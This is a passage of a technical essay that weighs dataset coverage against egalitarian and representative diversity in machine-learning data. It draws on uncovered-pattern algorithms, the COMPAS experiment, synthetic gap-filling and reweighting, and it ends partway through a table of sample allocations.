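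Coverage and diversity agree partly because of how coverage is defined. If the curator includes gender and ethnicity among the attributes to cover, a dataset with no women of some ethnicity has a coverage gap, and filling it also makes the dataset more diverse. But if the curator lists only lighting and camera angle, photographs of a single community can meet every minimum.

Asudeh and colleagues were concerned with "found data", which somebody else collected for another purpose. One of their examples is a Nikon camera that warned photographers when a subject had blinked. It wrongly classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed, an error Asudeh and colleagues attribute to too few East Asian faces in the training data.

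### Patterns and gaps

A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. If the attributes are place, gender and age, "rural women" fixes place and gender and leaves age open. The count of a pattern is the number of examples that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if its count is below a threshold chosen by the curator.

A dataset with too few rural women must also have too few young rural women, so reporting both is redundant. A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern that becomes covered by leaving any one of its fixed attributes open. The table below is a toy example from Asudeh and colleagues, with names in place of their zeros and ones.

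| Photograph | Place | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | Man | Young |
| 2 | City | Woman | Older |
| 3 | City | Woman | Young |
| 4 | City | Man | Older |
| 5 | City | Woman | Older |

Each of the three attributes can take one of two values or be left unspecified, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. With a threshold of one example, nine patterns are uncovered. All nine include "countryside", and the only maximal one is "countryside" with the other two attributes unspecified.

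A threshold of two adds three maximal uncovered patterns: young women, young men and older men, with one photograph each. The dataset still has at least two women, two men, two young people and two older people, so a curator who checked one attribute at a time would have noticed only that the countryside was missing.

Ten attributes with five values each give 6^10, or about 60 million, patterns, since each attribute can also be left unspecified. A search can skip most of them because every more specific version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, and every more general version of a covered pattern is also covered. The fastest of the three algorithms that Asudeh and colleagues tested moves from general patterns to specific ones until it finds an uncovered pattern. It then moves back through more general uncovered patterns until it reaches a maximal one, and skips all more general and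 more specific versions of that pattern.

No shortcut works for every dataset, because the list of maximal uncovered patterns can itself be enormous. The proof uses *n* people and *n* yes-or-no attributes, where *n* is even and each person has a "yes" on one attribute that nobody else shares. The threshold is *n*/2 + 1. Each "yes" matches only one person, which gives *n* maximal uncovered patterns. A pattern with "no" on half of the attributes rules out half of the people and so falls one short of the threshold. Leaving any of those attributes open brings one person back, which is enough. The total is therefore

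$$n + \binom{n}{n/2}$$

This total is 10 for four attributes, 184,776 for twenty and about 138 billion for forty. The proof mistakenly gives 2 to the power of *n* as a lower bound, which for four attributes would be 16. But the total nearly quadruples with every two attributes added, so the conclusion that no algorithm can always produce the full list in polynomial time still holds.

In practice, a curator can consider only short patterns, which combine few attributes. In a dataset of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, a threshold of 50 left several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one of these involved a single attribute, and fewer than forty involved two. Asudeh and colleagues consider short patterns more important because they describe larger regions. For example, they think having too few Hispanic men is worse than having too few married Hispanic men under 20.

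### Choosing what to collect

Suppose the curator of the five photographs wants at least one example of every pair of values. Four pairs are missing: rural women, rural men, young rural people and older rural people. A photograph of a young rural woman fills two of these gaps, and one of an older rural man fills the other two.

The greedy method of Asudeh and colleagues works the same way. At each step it picks the combination of values that fills the most remaining gaps, and it stops when none are left. Finding the smallest collection is NP-hard, but the greedy method's collection is larger by at most a logarithmic factor. The curator in the example still has no young man and no older woman from the countryside, because covering every pair doesn't cover every triple.

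### The COMPAS experiment

The main test used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for 6,889 people. The news organisation ProPublica published it while investigating software that predicts reoffending. Asudeh and colleagues chose four attributes: sex, age in four bands, race in four categories and marital status in seven. These have 224 possible combinations, so an even spread would put about 31 people in each.

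With a threshold of 10, each value on its own was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Nineteen involved two attributes, 23 involved three and 23 involved all four. The dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times, so a model could learn to predict the same for other widowed Hispanic people. To cover all the pairs of values, a human first had to rule out combinations that made little sense, such as people under 20 who were not single. The greedy method then listed five kinds of people to look for.

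The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict who had reoffended. It was right for 76% of people overall. They randomly set aside 20 of the dataset's 100 Hispanic women as a test set, then trained the model on everyone who wasn't a Hispanic woman plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, accuracy on the test set was below 50%. It rose as the researchers added more, though more slowly after about 40.

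Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout. Hispanic women make up about 1.5% of the records, so even a gain of 30 percentage points for them would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. A curator who looks only at that figure will miss a failure of this size.

The test set had only twenty people, so each counts for five percentage points, and "below 50%" means the model was right on at most nine of them. Nine out of twenty is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 23% to 68%. That whole range is below 76%, so the model probably did worse on a group it had never seen. Asudeh and colleagues treat the slowdown near 40 as support for the statistical rule of thumb that a group needs about 30 members, but it could easily be chance.

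The two halves of the study also deal with different kinds of gaps. The 65 real gaps had fewer than ten people each, too few to test, so the researchers created an artificial gap by removing Hispanic women, who were already covered with 100 records, well above the threshold of 10.

They did the same with two other groups, women and men in the "other races" category. Accuracy was 39% for the women and 59% for the men, although the training data contained nobody from the group being tested. They attribute the difference to these men behaving more like the people who remained in the data. The number of examples from a group therefore doesn't determine a model's error on that group, and a minimum that is enough for one group may be too low for another.

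### When a representative sample is large enough

Asudeh and colleagues write that "it is not enough for the training data to be representative", since rarer categories also need enough examples. How far a representative sample falls short depends on its size. If the smallest group has share *p* of the reference population and the threshold is *t*, a proportional sample reaches the threshold when its size is

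$$n = \frac{t}{p}$$

If every group needs at least 30 examples and the smallest group makes up 2% of the population, a proportional dataset needs 30/0.02, or 1,500 examples. With equal shares of four groups, 4 × 30 = 120 examples are enough. The figure of 1,500 is correct only if the curator fixes the proportions. In a random sample of 1,500, the smallest group has only about an even chance of reaching 30, and a curator who wants to be 95% sure needs roughly 2,000 examples.

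Suppose the four groups make up 60, 25, 13 and 2% of the population. If the dataset has between 120 and 1,500 examples, a curator can include at least 30 from every group without making the groups equal. The table shows how much of a proportional sample the curator would have to replace to reach that minimum, and how much to make the groups equal.

| Sample size | Smallest group in a proportional sample | Replace to reach 30 in every group | Replace to reach equal shares |
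|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 35% | 35% |
| 300 | 6 | 8% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 35% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0% | 35% |

With 120 examples, minimum-count coverage and egalitarian diversity require the same dataset. A larger dataset can meet the minimum while staying closer to the population's shares, but equal shares differ from the population's by the same amount at any size. A dataset of 10,000 photographs of these four groups can match the population exactly and still include 200 examples of the smallest group. Minimum-count coverage therefore favours egalitarian diversity only when the dataset is so small that matching the population would leave the smallest group below the minimum.

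*Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives a medical example of the same difference. A dataset has 150 patients with a moderate form of a disease, which is 0.30 times the number with the mild form, and the threshold is 200. Doubling every group would bring the moderate cases to 300, enough for the dataset to pass, but it would not change the ratio or any measure of egalitarian diversity based on shares.

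### Combinations of attributes

Four is a small number of groups, and combinations of attributes can be much rarer than any single value. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied intensive-care records from a Boston hospital in which 2.37% of patients are Asian, 43.4% are women and 15.45% are 45 or younger. If these attributes were unrelated, Asian women aged 45 or younger would be about 0.16% of patients. A proportional sample would need about 19,000 patients to include 30 of them, compared with about 1,300 to include 30 Asian patients of any age or gender. COMPAS had two widowed Hispanic people among 6,889, so a sample with the same proportions would need over 34,000 people to include ten.

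Equal shares on each attribute don't solve this. Take a dataset of 120 photographs made up as follows.

| Age | Gender | Place | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Woman | City | 30 |
| Young | Man | Countryside | 30 |
| Older | Woman | Countryside | 30 |
| Older | Man | City | 30 |

Half the people are women, half are young and half live in the city. Each pair of attributes is balanced too, with 30 young women, 30 rural men and so on, so Blau's index is at its maximum for each attribute and each pair. Yet there are no young rural women, young urban men, older urban women or older rural men, which leaves four of the eight combinations of all three attributes empty.

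Real collections have similar gaps. In *Chameleon*, Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024) counted 756 photographs in FERET, a standard collection of faces. Of these, 452 showed men and 304 showed women, both well above their threshold of 100. Only ten showed Middle Eastern people, and only one of those showed a woman.

A dataset can also lack pictures that combine a particular group with a particular subject. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the overall frequency of a visual concept is an average of its frequencies within each class of image, weighted by class size. Many sets of frequencies have the same average. For example, if half of a dataset's pictures show weddings, half show markets, and 20% of the total come from South Asia, then South Asia could account for 20% of each half, or for 40% of the market pictures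 and none of the wedding pictures.

### Continuous features and unlabelled images

Patterns are built from categories, but some attributes, such as age, don't divide naturally into them. If a curator splits age at 35, people aged 35 and 36 fall into different groups. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a point in the feature space as covered if at least *k* examples lie within a chosen distance of it.

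With two features, the algorithm divides the plane into cells in which every point has the same *k* nearest examples, then checks which parts of each cell are close enough to all *k*. This becomes impractical with many features, so the method instead draws random points, checks whether each is covered, and estimates the uncovered region from the results. The paper also warns that poor coverage doesn't always produce a poor model. In classification, a thinly covered region far from the boundary between two classes may make no difference.

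Like spread, this kind of coverage depends on the chosen features. If the only features are age and income, members of a single community can cover the whole space.

Software for testing datasets now applies the same idea to embeddings. In DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of one such tool, an image is uncovered if fewer than *k* others lie within a radius *r* that satisfies

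$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}\, r^{d}}{\Gamma(1 + d/2)} = \frac{2k}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of images, *d* is the number of features and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The left-hand side is the volume of a ball of radius *r*. If the images were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length one, such a ball inside the cube would hold 2*k* of them on average, so the rule looks for places with less than half the expected density.

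With many features, most of the ball lies outside the cube and the rule stops working. For 10,000 images, 512 features and a *k* of 20, the radius is about 5.5, but two random points in the cube are typically about 9.2 apart. Even perfectly uniform data would count as entirely uncovered. The tool also has an adaptive version that flags the most isolated images, which helps a curator decide where to look first, but it flags the same percentage however good or bad the dataset is.

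To apply minimum counts to social groups in photographs, a curator has to know which group each person belongs to. Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, in *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, show why automatic labels are risky for small groups. They report results for three classifiers on 3,000 faces, only 20 of which were women's. The classifiers were 96% to 98% accurate overall, but only 8% to 22% of the faces they labelled as women's were women's. A curator who relied on those labels could believe that the dataset had enough women when it had hardly any.

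Human labelling is reliable but expensive, particularly for showing that a group is missing. People checking whether a dataset has 100 women can stop once they have found 100, but if there are fewer, they might have to look at every picture. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) describes a cheaper procedure, which shows people a set of pictures and asks whether it contains at least one member of the group. If the answer is no, the whole set is ruled out. Otherwise, the procedure asks about smaller sets, and it stops once it has found enough members. If a dataset had 3,000 photographs and no women, 60 questions about sets of 50 would be enough to show this. The paper proves that the number of questions is close to the lowest possible and extends the procedure to combinations such as race and gender.

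The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) also reviews methods for text, speech and graphs. For text, a curator also has to choose whether an attribute describes the writer or the people in the text. For example, a collection with thousands of articles about rural women may contain almost none by them.

### Filling gaps with generated examples

Once a curator knows what is missing, the obvious remedy is to collect more real data. Shahbazi and colleagues describe ways to draw on several existing sources until each group reaches its minimum at the lowest cost. If there are two groups and the sources cost about the same, it is best to use the source most likely to supply an example from the rarer group.

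When no such source exists, a generative model can make the missing examples. Erfanian and colleagues used the image generator DALL·E 2 to bring three racial groups in the FERET face dataset up to 100 pictures each. They rejected any picture whose embedding was too unlike the existing data or that human judges found unrealistic. Of 307 pictures, 231 passed, and the total cost was $4.91. They then retrained a model that predicts race from a face and tested it only on real photographs. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

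| Group | Real pictures | Generated pictures | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 19 | 81 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | 10 | 90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| All groups | 756 | 231 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Scores rose for all three groups, while the overall score fell by 0.06. The collection had only ten real Middle Eastern faces, so the result for that group depends on very few photographs. The repair also covered only race, so the 90 new Middle Eastern faces would have met the minimum even if all of them were male. A filter that rejects pictures unlike the existing ones may also reject some of the variety the dataset lacked.

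*MedEqualizer* adapts this approach to the hospital records. Salarian and colleagues wanted to produce synthetic patients that researchers could use without privacy restrictions, but generators can make small groups even smaller. They therefore looked for uncovered combinations of age, race and gender and added records for them before training the generator. This improved demographic balance, which they measured as the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the synthetic data to its share of the real data. The measure is zero when the two shares match, so a perfect score would keep Asian patients at their real share of 2.37%. They used minimum counts to pursue representative diversity, with the hospital's patients as the reference population.

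Both methods require group labels. BRIDGE, the method introduced in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), fills gaps in a learned feature space without them. It trains an image model on unlabelled images and measures each image's average squared distance to its 100 nearest neighbours. It then selects 500 images from relatively sparse regions, uses an image generator to make five variants of each, and continues training on the enlarged collection. Over several rounds, the collection grows from about 10,000 images to about 20,000.

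On five collections, BRIDGE raised average accuracy across seven recognition tasks by 2.4 to 10.6 percentage points over ordinary training, but it also trained for about 1.5 times as many steps. In separate experiments with equal numbers of steps, the gain was 2.0 to 2.8 points for three training methods. The placement of the new images also mattered, as choosing uniformly at random which pictures to vary gave results 6.6 to 6.8 points lower. Generated images averaged 41.5%, about the same as the 40.7% for real images that the researchers had held back.

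One comparison directly tested equal shares, using images from 100 classes of object. A set with very unequal class sizes and a balanced set of the same size scored within 0.1 points of each other, whereas BRIDGE added 11.1 points to the unequal set. Equal shares of labelled classes had evidently done little to fill the gaps in the feature space. The result may not carry over to groups of people, because the classes were objects and the seven tasks involved things such as cars, flowers and pets.

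BRIDGE also leaves out the most isolated 1% of pictures, because many are damaged or too unusual for the generator to vary faithfully. Accuracy was 7.8 to 8.0 points lower when the researchers chose from the extreme end instead. If a community has only a handful of photographs in the collection, they could all fall within that 1%, and BRIDGE would generate nothing for that community.

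## Does a representative concept of diversity remove the conflict?

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite Celis and colleagues for a trade-off between coverage and sociocultural diversity. Their argument that this is compatible with the work of Asudeh and colleagues takes up a single paragraph of a long paper. In steps, it is:

1. Covering the feature space means being representative of the whole feature space.
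2. Representative diversity has the same goal for a subset of the features, those that record group membership, and the same kinds of measure apply to both.
3. Coverage and representative diversity therefore don't conflict.
4. Egalitarian diversity conflicts with representativeness whenever the groups in the reference population differ in size.
5. The work that reports a trade-off and the work that reports agreement use different concepts of diversity.
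6. Their findings are therefore compatible.

The opening premise is implicit. They write "coverage over the entire feature space" when posing the problem and "representativeness of the entire feature space" when solving it. They also don't say which paper uses which concept, but the argument works only if Celis and colleagues use the egalitarian concept and Asudeh and colleagues use the representative one.

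### What a full match guarantees

If coverage means distribution matching, the claim that it agrees with representative diversity is a small theorem. Let *P*(*x*, *g*) be the fraction of the population with feature values *x* and group *g*, and let *Q*(*x*, *g*) be the same fraction for the dataset. This is the joint distribution, because it covers features and groups together. A group's share is the sum over all feature values, so if the two joint distributions are equal,

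$$Q(g) = \sum_x Q(x,g) = \sum_x P(x,g) = P(g)$$

An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. The fraction of the dataset that a curator would have to replace to get the group shares right is never more than the fraction needed to match everything:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |Q(g)-P(g)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \sum_x |Q(x,g)-P(x,g)|$$

A surplus of one kind of example within a group can cancel a shortage of another, so if replacing 5% of the dataset would make it match the population in every respect, replacing at most 5% would correct the group shares.

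In a small dataset, the aims of matching the joint distribution and matching the group shares can still differ slightly. Suppose group B makes up 62% of a population and all its photographs are alike, while group A makes up the other 38% and consists of 38 types with 1% each. If a curator can keep ten photographs, seven from B and three from A come closest to the joint distribution, though 35% of the selection would have to be replaced to match it exactly. Six from B and four from A would be closer to the true group shares, but 36% would have to be replaced. The two aims differ less as the dataset grows.

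The theorem also requires the features to include or determine group membership. If a model's learned features don't distinguish two communities' photographs, a dataset drawn entirely from one community can match the population's features perfectly. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from a Spanish hospital's chest X-rays. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and variation of learned image features in two collections. Leaving out one of the hospital's two scanners changed this distance more than leaving out all the women or all the men, so a curator relying on it would treat the missing scanner as the larger gap.

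The converse of the theorem is false. A dataset can have the right group shares and still be unrepresentative within each group, as in this made-up example.

| Kind of photograph | Population | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, day | 40% | 30% |
| Group A, night | 40% | 50% |
| Group B, day | 10% | 20% |
| Group B, night | 10% | 0% |

Group B makes up 20% of both the dataset and the population, so the dataset has perfect representative diversity. The lighting also matches, since half the pictures in each were taken in daytime. But the dataset has no night pictures of group B, perhaps because most of B's photographs came from tourists on day trips. The curator would have to replace 20% of the dataset to match the population's combinations of group and lighting.

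When the group shares are right, the total mismatch is an average of the mismatches within the groups, weighted by their shares:

$$D = \sum_g P(g)\, D_g$$

where $D_g$ is the fraction of group *g*'s examples that the curator would have to replace. Here that is 12.5% for A and 50% for B, so *D* = 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The weighting hides problems in small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population and every one of its examples is of the wrong kind, the total rises by only 0.02. A dataset can therefore be very close to the population overall and still misrepresent a small group completely.

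Survey statisticians once hoped that correlation would solve this problem. Chasalow and Levy describe purposive sampling, in which the surveyor matches the sample to known averages and expects related variables to match too. In the textbook example, a surveyor estimates the average length of people's right arms by selecting people whose left arms are of average length. Most correlations are weaker than that, and surveyors who tried the method ran into difficulties. The statistician Margaret Hogg argued that only a random sample justifies an inference from the variables one has checked to those one can't check. Likewise, a dataset drawn at random from the population matches it on average in every variable, including group shares, whereas proportional quotas filled from whatever data is available guarantee only the shares.

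Engineers who certify aircraft systems already check representativeness and coverage separately. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) tests whether data are representative by comparing each operating parameter, one at a time, with its prescribed distribution, and it separately requires coverage of pairs of parameters. The dataset in the table would pass the check on each attribute but fail the check on pairs.

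### Do the two cited papers fit the diagnosis?

The premise that coverage means representativeness doesn't fit either cited paper. This is an inference from their definitions and results, not a finding reported in either paper.

In their 2016 paper, Celis and colleagues used an egalitarian measure of group diversity, as the diagnosis requires, but measured coverage as spread. Equal quotas significantly reduced spread only when men were scarce in the pool, which seems to fit the diagnosis. However, Celis and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as the number of pictures of men grows, even if men's share of the pool stays the same. If the pool were ten times larger and still 10% male, equal quotas would be just as unrepresentative, but the curator would have about 440 pictures of men to choose from instead of 44, and could probably find 20 that differ from each other and from the pictures of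 women. Unlike a conflict with distribution matching, which depends on the groups' shares, a conflict with spread therefore depends on which pictures are available.

The 2018 version of the paper allows a more direct test, because Celis and colleagues tried both equal and proportional quotas on the Adult census records. If the diagnosis applied to spread, equal quotas should have reduced it and proportional quotas should not have. That held for race, but for gender, proportional quotas reduced spread and equal quotas did not.

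An experiment by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard shows the reversal more clearly. They drew samples of about 31,000 from about 157,000 Californian census records, matching some to the population by age, sex and race and selecting others for spread with a determinantal point process. The entropy of the racial shares, an egalitarian measure with a maximum here of about 2.20, was 1.18 in the matched samples and 1.94 in the spread-out ones. The spread-out samples were further from the population; for instance, their earth mover's distance from the full data on weekly working hours was 1.15, compared with 0.07 for the matched samples. So selecting for spread increased egalitarian diversity and reduced representative diversity, the opposite of the pairing that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga propose. However, race was one of the recorded features, so the sampler may have selected for racial variety directly.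 Celis and colleagues worked with photographs, where group membership wasn't a feature, and found that selecting for spread could make a balanced pool less balanced.

The paper cited as evidence that the two aims agree fits even less well. Asudeh and colleagues deny that a representative dataset is enough, and they require minimum counts. They write that they took the idea of coverage from "the literature on diversity", so their work applies a single idea and doesn't show that two separate aims agree. Under their definition, representative diversity can conflict with coverage when a proportional sample is too small to meet the minimum counts.

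The contradiction was also milder than the diagnosis makes it seem, since Celis and colleagues still recommended their method as "the best of both worlds". Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are right that distribution matching agrees with representative diversity and conflicts with egalitarian diversity when groups differ in size. But when coverage means spread or minimum counts, choosing a concept of diversity doesn't settle whether coverage and diversity conflict.

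### A defence of the diagnosis

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga could reply that they took the word "representative" from their sources. In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Celis and colleagues ask whether fair samples can also be "adequately representative of the feature space", and in their 2018 paper they refer to a "representative, i.e., diverse" subset. A reader who takes these phrases literally will think that by diversity they meant representativeness, although their formula measures volume.

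Many researchers use "coverage" to mean distribution matching. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) studied how to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model, or training it further for a particular task. They clustered the examples by their embeddings and measured coverage by how closely a selection's distribution over the clusters matched that of the full data. Across three question-answering datasets and two models, random selection always matched best, and poorer matches were associated with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) likewise lists coverage and "distributional representativeness" together as the aims of diversity-based selection.

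But even Pandia and colleagues don't keep to one meaning. Their selection method makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and takes one example from each. A cluster of 500 similar questions therefore contributes one example, the same as a cluster of five, which moves the selection away from the original proportions and towards spread. The clustering method partly offsets this by making more clusters where examples are dense. They tested the method on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied mixture of training texts. Training on the 5% it selected gave a score of 62.6% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.2% for a random 5%, but 31.8% against 36.5% on a programming test. They say the method does better on varied data because random samples are less balanced. But a random sample of 2,500 reproduces the share of any large domain to within a percentage point or two, so matching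 those shares more closely is unlikely to explain much of the gain on the knowledge test.

Other researchers treat representativeness and diversity as competing aims. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) break each example into learned factors, which might correspond to a colour or a material. An example scores high on representativeness if it has many of the dataset's common factors, and high on diversity if it has rare ones. Their method favours common factors early in training and rare ones later. They also warn that a selection can include the centre of every cluster and still miss common attributes that don't line up with the clusters.

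The best reply is that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are still right about the general point that people should choose a concept before they choose a measure. The objection above only extends this point from "diversity" to "coverage". The advice is needed. Zhao (2024), in *Position*, examined how 135 image and text datasets used the word "diversity" and found it applied to everything from ethnicity to weather, verbs and styles of dress. However, this reply defends only the method, not the specific claim that different concepts of diversity explain why these two papers disagree.

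That claim seems to have attracted little direct discussion. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, cite the paper approvingly for its account of mismatches between the reasons for diversity and its measures, but their subject is the AI workforce. Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, don't respond to the claim, but they make the opposite pairing by connecting "coverage-based diversity" with egalitarian diversity. In research on recommender systems, they write, coverage-based diversity is greatest when the groups of items are as varied as possible. They also cite the 2016 paper by Celis and colleagues as an example of promoting diversity to achieve fairness, whereas Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite it for a trade-off.

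### Representative of which population?

Even for distribution matching, the argument depends on the unstated assumption that coverage and diversity refer to the same population. Suppose a company wants its dataset to match the inputs its current users send, but wants the people in it to match the country's residents. If the users aren't a cross-section of the residents, no dataset can meet both aims, although each is representative.

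Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that the choice of reference population is often "value-driven". For university admissions, it could be the general population, graduates in relevant fields, or earlier applicants. Stinson and Vlaad show how much this choice matters for the share of women in AI. Representative diversity requires 52% women if the reference is the general population, but 37% if it is computer science graduates when women's share of them was at its historical peak. Whether a workforce that was 45% women would have too few therefore depends on the reference population.

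The same choice arises for data. For example, an app might assess photographs of a skin condition from two groups of people, A and B. The shares below are invented.

| Reference population | B's share | Dataset with 20% from B | Dataset with 50% from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the country | 20% | Representative | Too many from B |
| Current users of the app | 10% | Too many from B | Too many from B |
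| Patients with the condition | 50% | Too few from B | Representative |
| People worldwide | 60% | Too few from B | Too few from B |

Egalitarian diversity and distribution matching conflict for every reference population in the table except patients, where equal shares are also representative shares. Current users are a particularly problematic reference because members of group B may stop using the app if it works badly for them, and a dataset that matches the remaining users would then contain even fewer examples from B.

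Sometimes the reference population is just the pool the curator started with. Celis and colleagues cite a study of image searches for "CEO" in which 11% of the top 100 results showed women, although women held 27% of CEO jobs. A curator who downloads those results and samples them proportionally gets a dataset that is 11% women, which is representative of the search results but not of CEOs.

The better dataset for training a model can also change when the model is applied to a different population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from the Californian records, using either the matched samples or samples that favoured unusual records, meaning those far from their nearest neighbours. In California, the matched samples gave the lower error, 0.79 compared with 0.83. In the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the same models did better when trained on the samples favouring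 unusual records in 41 of the 50 places, by about 4% on average. A sample that represents California well may not represent other places, and the unusual records presumably helped where the population was different.

In many applications nobody knows the population's distribution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines the population as every observation that could occur where the system is used, and notes that nobody can show that data match an unknown distribution. The collision-avoidance engineers instead prescribe a distribution for each parameter and test against it. A curator of photographs could do the same, but would then have to justify the prescribed group shares instead of looking them up.

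### Small groups in a representative sample

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also warn that if an ethnic group is a small part of the population, representative diversity makes it an equally small part of the dataset, and the model may perform worse for that group. Native Americans, for example, make up 0.9% of the Californian records, so a matched sample of 31,000 contains about 280 of them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured how much the predicted incomes of White and Native American people depended on race when true income was held fixed. On this measure, where zero means no dependence, models trained on matched samples scored 0.0017 and models trained on the more unusual records scored 0.0010. This measures unequal treatment, not accuracy for Native Americans, and the models trained on the more unusual records were less accurate overall in California.

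Fazelpour and De-Arteaga conclude that such cases don't show an inherent trade-off between fairness and diversity. The trade-off is with representative diversity, and it matters only if there is a good reason to want that kind of diversity. This is correct, but it weakens their solution to the original problem, because representative diversity was the concept that agreed with distribution matching. If a curator gives it up and overrepresents a small group to protect that group, the dataset's distribution again differs from the population's.

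## When does equal representation conflict with representativeness, and what does it cost?

Giving every group an equal share of a dataset matches their shares of the population only if the groups are the same size in the population. Steel and colleagues make this point for two categories, where egalitarian and representative diversity coincide only if both categories are equally common in the reference population. They add that debates about women in science often treat gender as two categories of about equal size. For the two kinds of diversity to coincide with *K* groups, each group must make up 1/*K* of the population, which is rare for ethnicity, language or region.

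The gap between proportional and equal representation is the fraction of a proportional dataset that the curator would have to replace to make the groups equal in size (the total variation distance). It is 0.15 for the earlier population, with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20%, and 0.40 for two groups with shares of 90 and 10%.

The distance also depends on how the curator draws the categories. Suppose the 10% group consists of two communities, each 5% of the population. If the curator counts them separately, equal shares give each of the three groups a third of the dataset. The two communities then make up 67% of the dataset, and the distance rises from 0.40 to 0.57, although the population hasn't changed.

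### The other features

When groups differ in size, the conflict that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe always arises if group membership is one of the features. It arises in the other features only if the groups also differ in those features, a condition that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga leave out.

With two groups, A and B, this follows from a line of algebra. Let $p_B$ be B's share of the population and $q_B$ its share of the dataset, and suppose the curator draws at random within each group. The difference between the dataset and the population at any combination *x* of the other features is

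$$Q(x) - P(x) = (q_B - p_B)\,\bigl(P(x \mid B) - P(x \mid A)\bigr)$$

so the total variation distance for those features is the change in B's share multiplied by the distance between the two groups. Suppose 30% of A's photographs and 50% of B's show night scenes. In a population that is 90% A, 32% of photographs show night scenes, and in a dataset with equal shares, 40% do. The gap of 0.08 is 0.40 × 0.20. If 30% of both groups' photographs showed night scenes, equal shares would leave the lighting exactly as it was.

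Groups can also have the same features but differ in the outcome the model predicts. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) analyse two groups with identical feature distributions, one of which has a higher average outcome. For example, people in A might earn more than people in B of the same age and education. A model without group membership as an input will predict a mixture of the two groups' incomes. If B is a tenth of the population, a model trained on proportional data will make predictions a tenth of the way from A's average to B's, while one trained on equal shares will make predictions halfway between them. Equal shares cover age and education just as well, but they make the model's predictions for the population too low on average.

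### Correcting the shares with weights

A curator can keep equal numbers and still recover the population's proportions by weighting the examples. Each example's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the dataset. With 500 photographs from each group and a population that is 90% A, each photograph from A counts as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each from B as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the weighted totals are 900 and 100. The weighted share of night scenes also returns to 32%, apart from sampling error.

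The dataset is then egalitarian in its raw counts and representative in its weighted totals, so the two concepts are less opposed than the raw shares suggest. The cost is a less precise estimate of the population average. Suppose the curator wants to estimate the average number of people in a photograph. The weighted estimate multiplies each group's average by its population share and adds up the results. If group *g* has a population share of $p_g$ and supplies $n_g$ of the *n* examples, and the quantity has the same variance σ² within every group, the variance of the estimate is

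$$V = \sum_{g} \frac{p_g^2\,\sigma^2}{n_g}$$

In a proportional dataset $n_g$ is $p_g n$, and since the shares add up to one, the variance is σ²/*n*. With equal shares $n_g$ is *n*/*K*, which gives

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\; K\sum_{g} p_g^2$$

Equal shares therefore multiply the variance by *K* times the sum of the squared population shares. The sum of squared shares equals one minus the population's Blau index, so equal shares increase the variance more when the population is less diverse in the egalitarian sense.

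For the 90/10 population, the factor is 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. A dataset of 1,000 examples then has an effective sample size of 1,000/1.64, or about 610, meaning it estimates the population average only as precisely as a simple random sample of that size. For the four groups, the factor is 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 and the effective sample size is about 893.

In return, the small group in the 90/10 case has 500 examples instead of 100, which cuts the standard error of any estimate about that group by more than half. A curator can also choose something in between. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations guide to household surveys, recommend considering a compromise by the statistician Leslie Kish. It makes each group's sample proportional to

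$$\sqrt{p_g^2 + 1/K^2}$$

The table shows all three allocations for 1,000 examples from the 90/10 population. It gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for estimating a proportion near one half.

| Allocation | From A | From B | Effective size for the population | Margin, population | Margin, A | Margin, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
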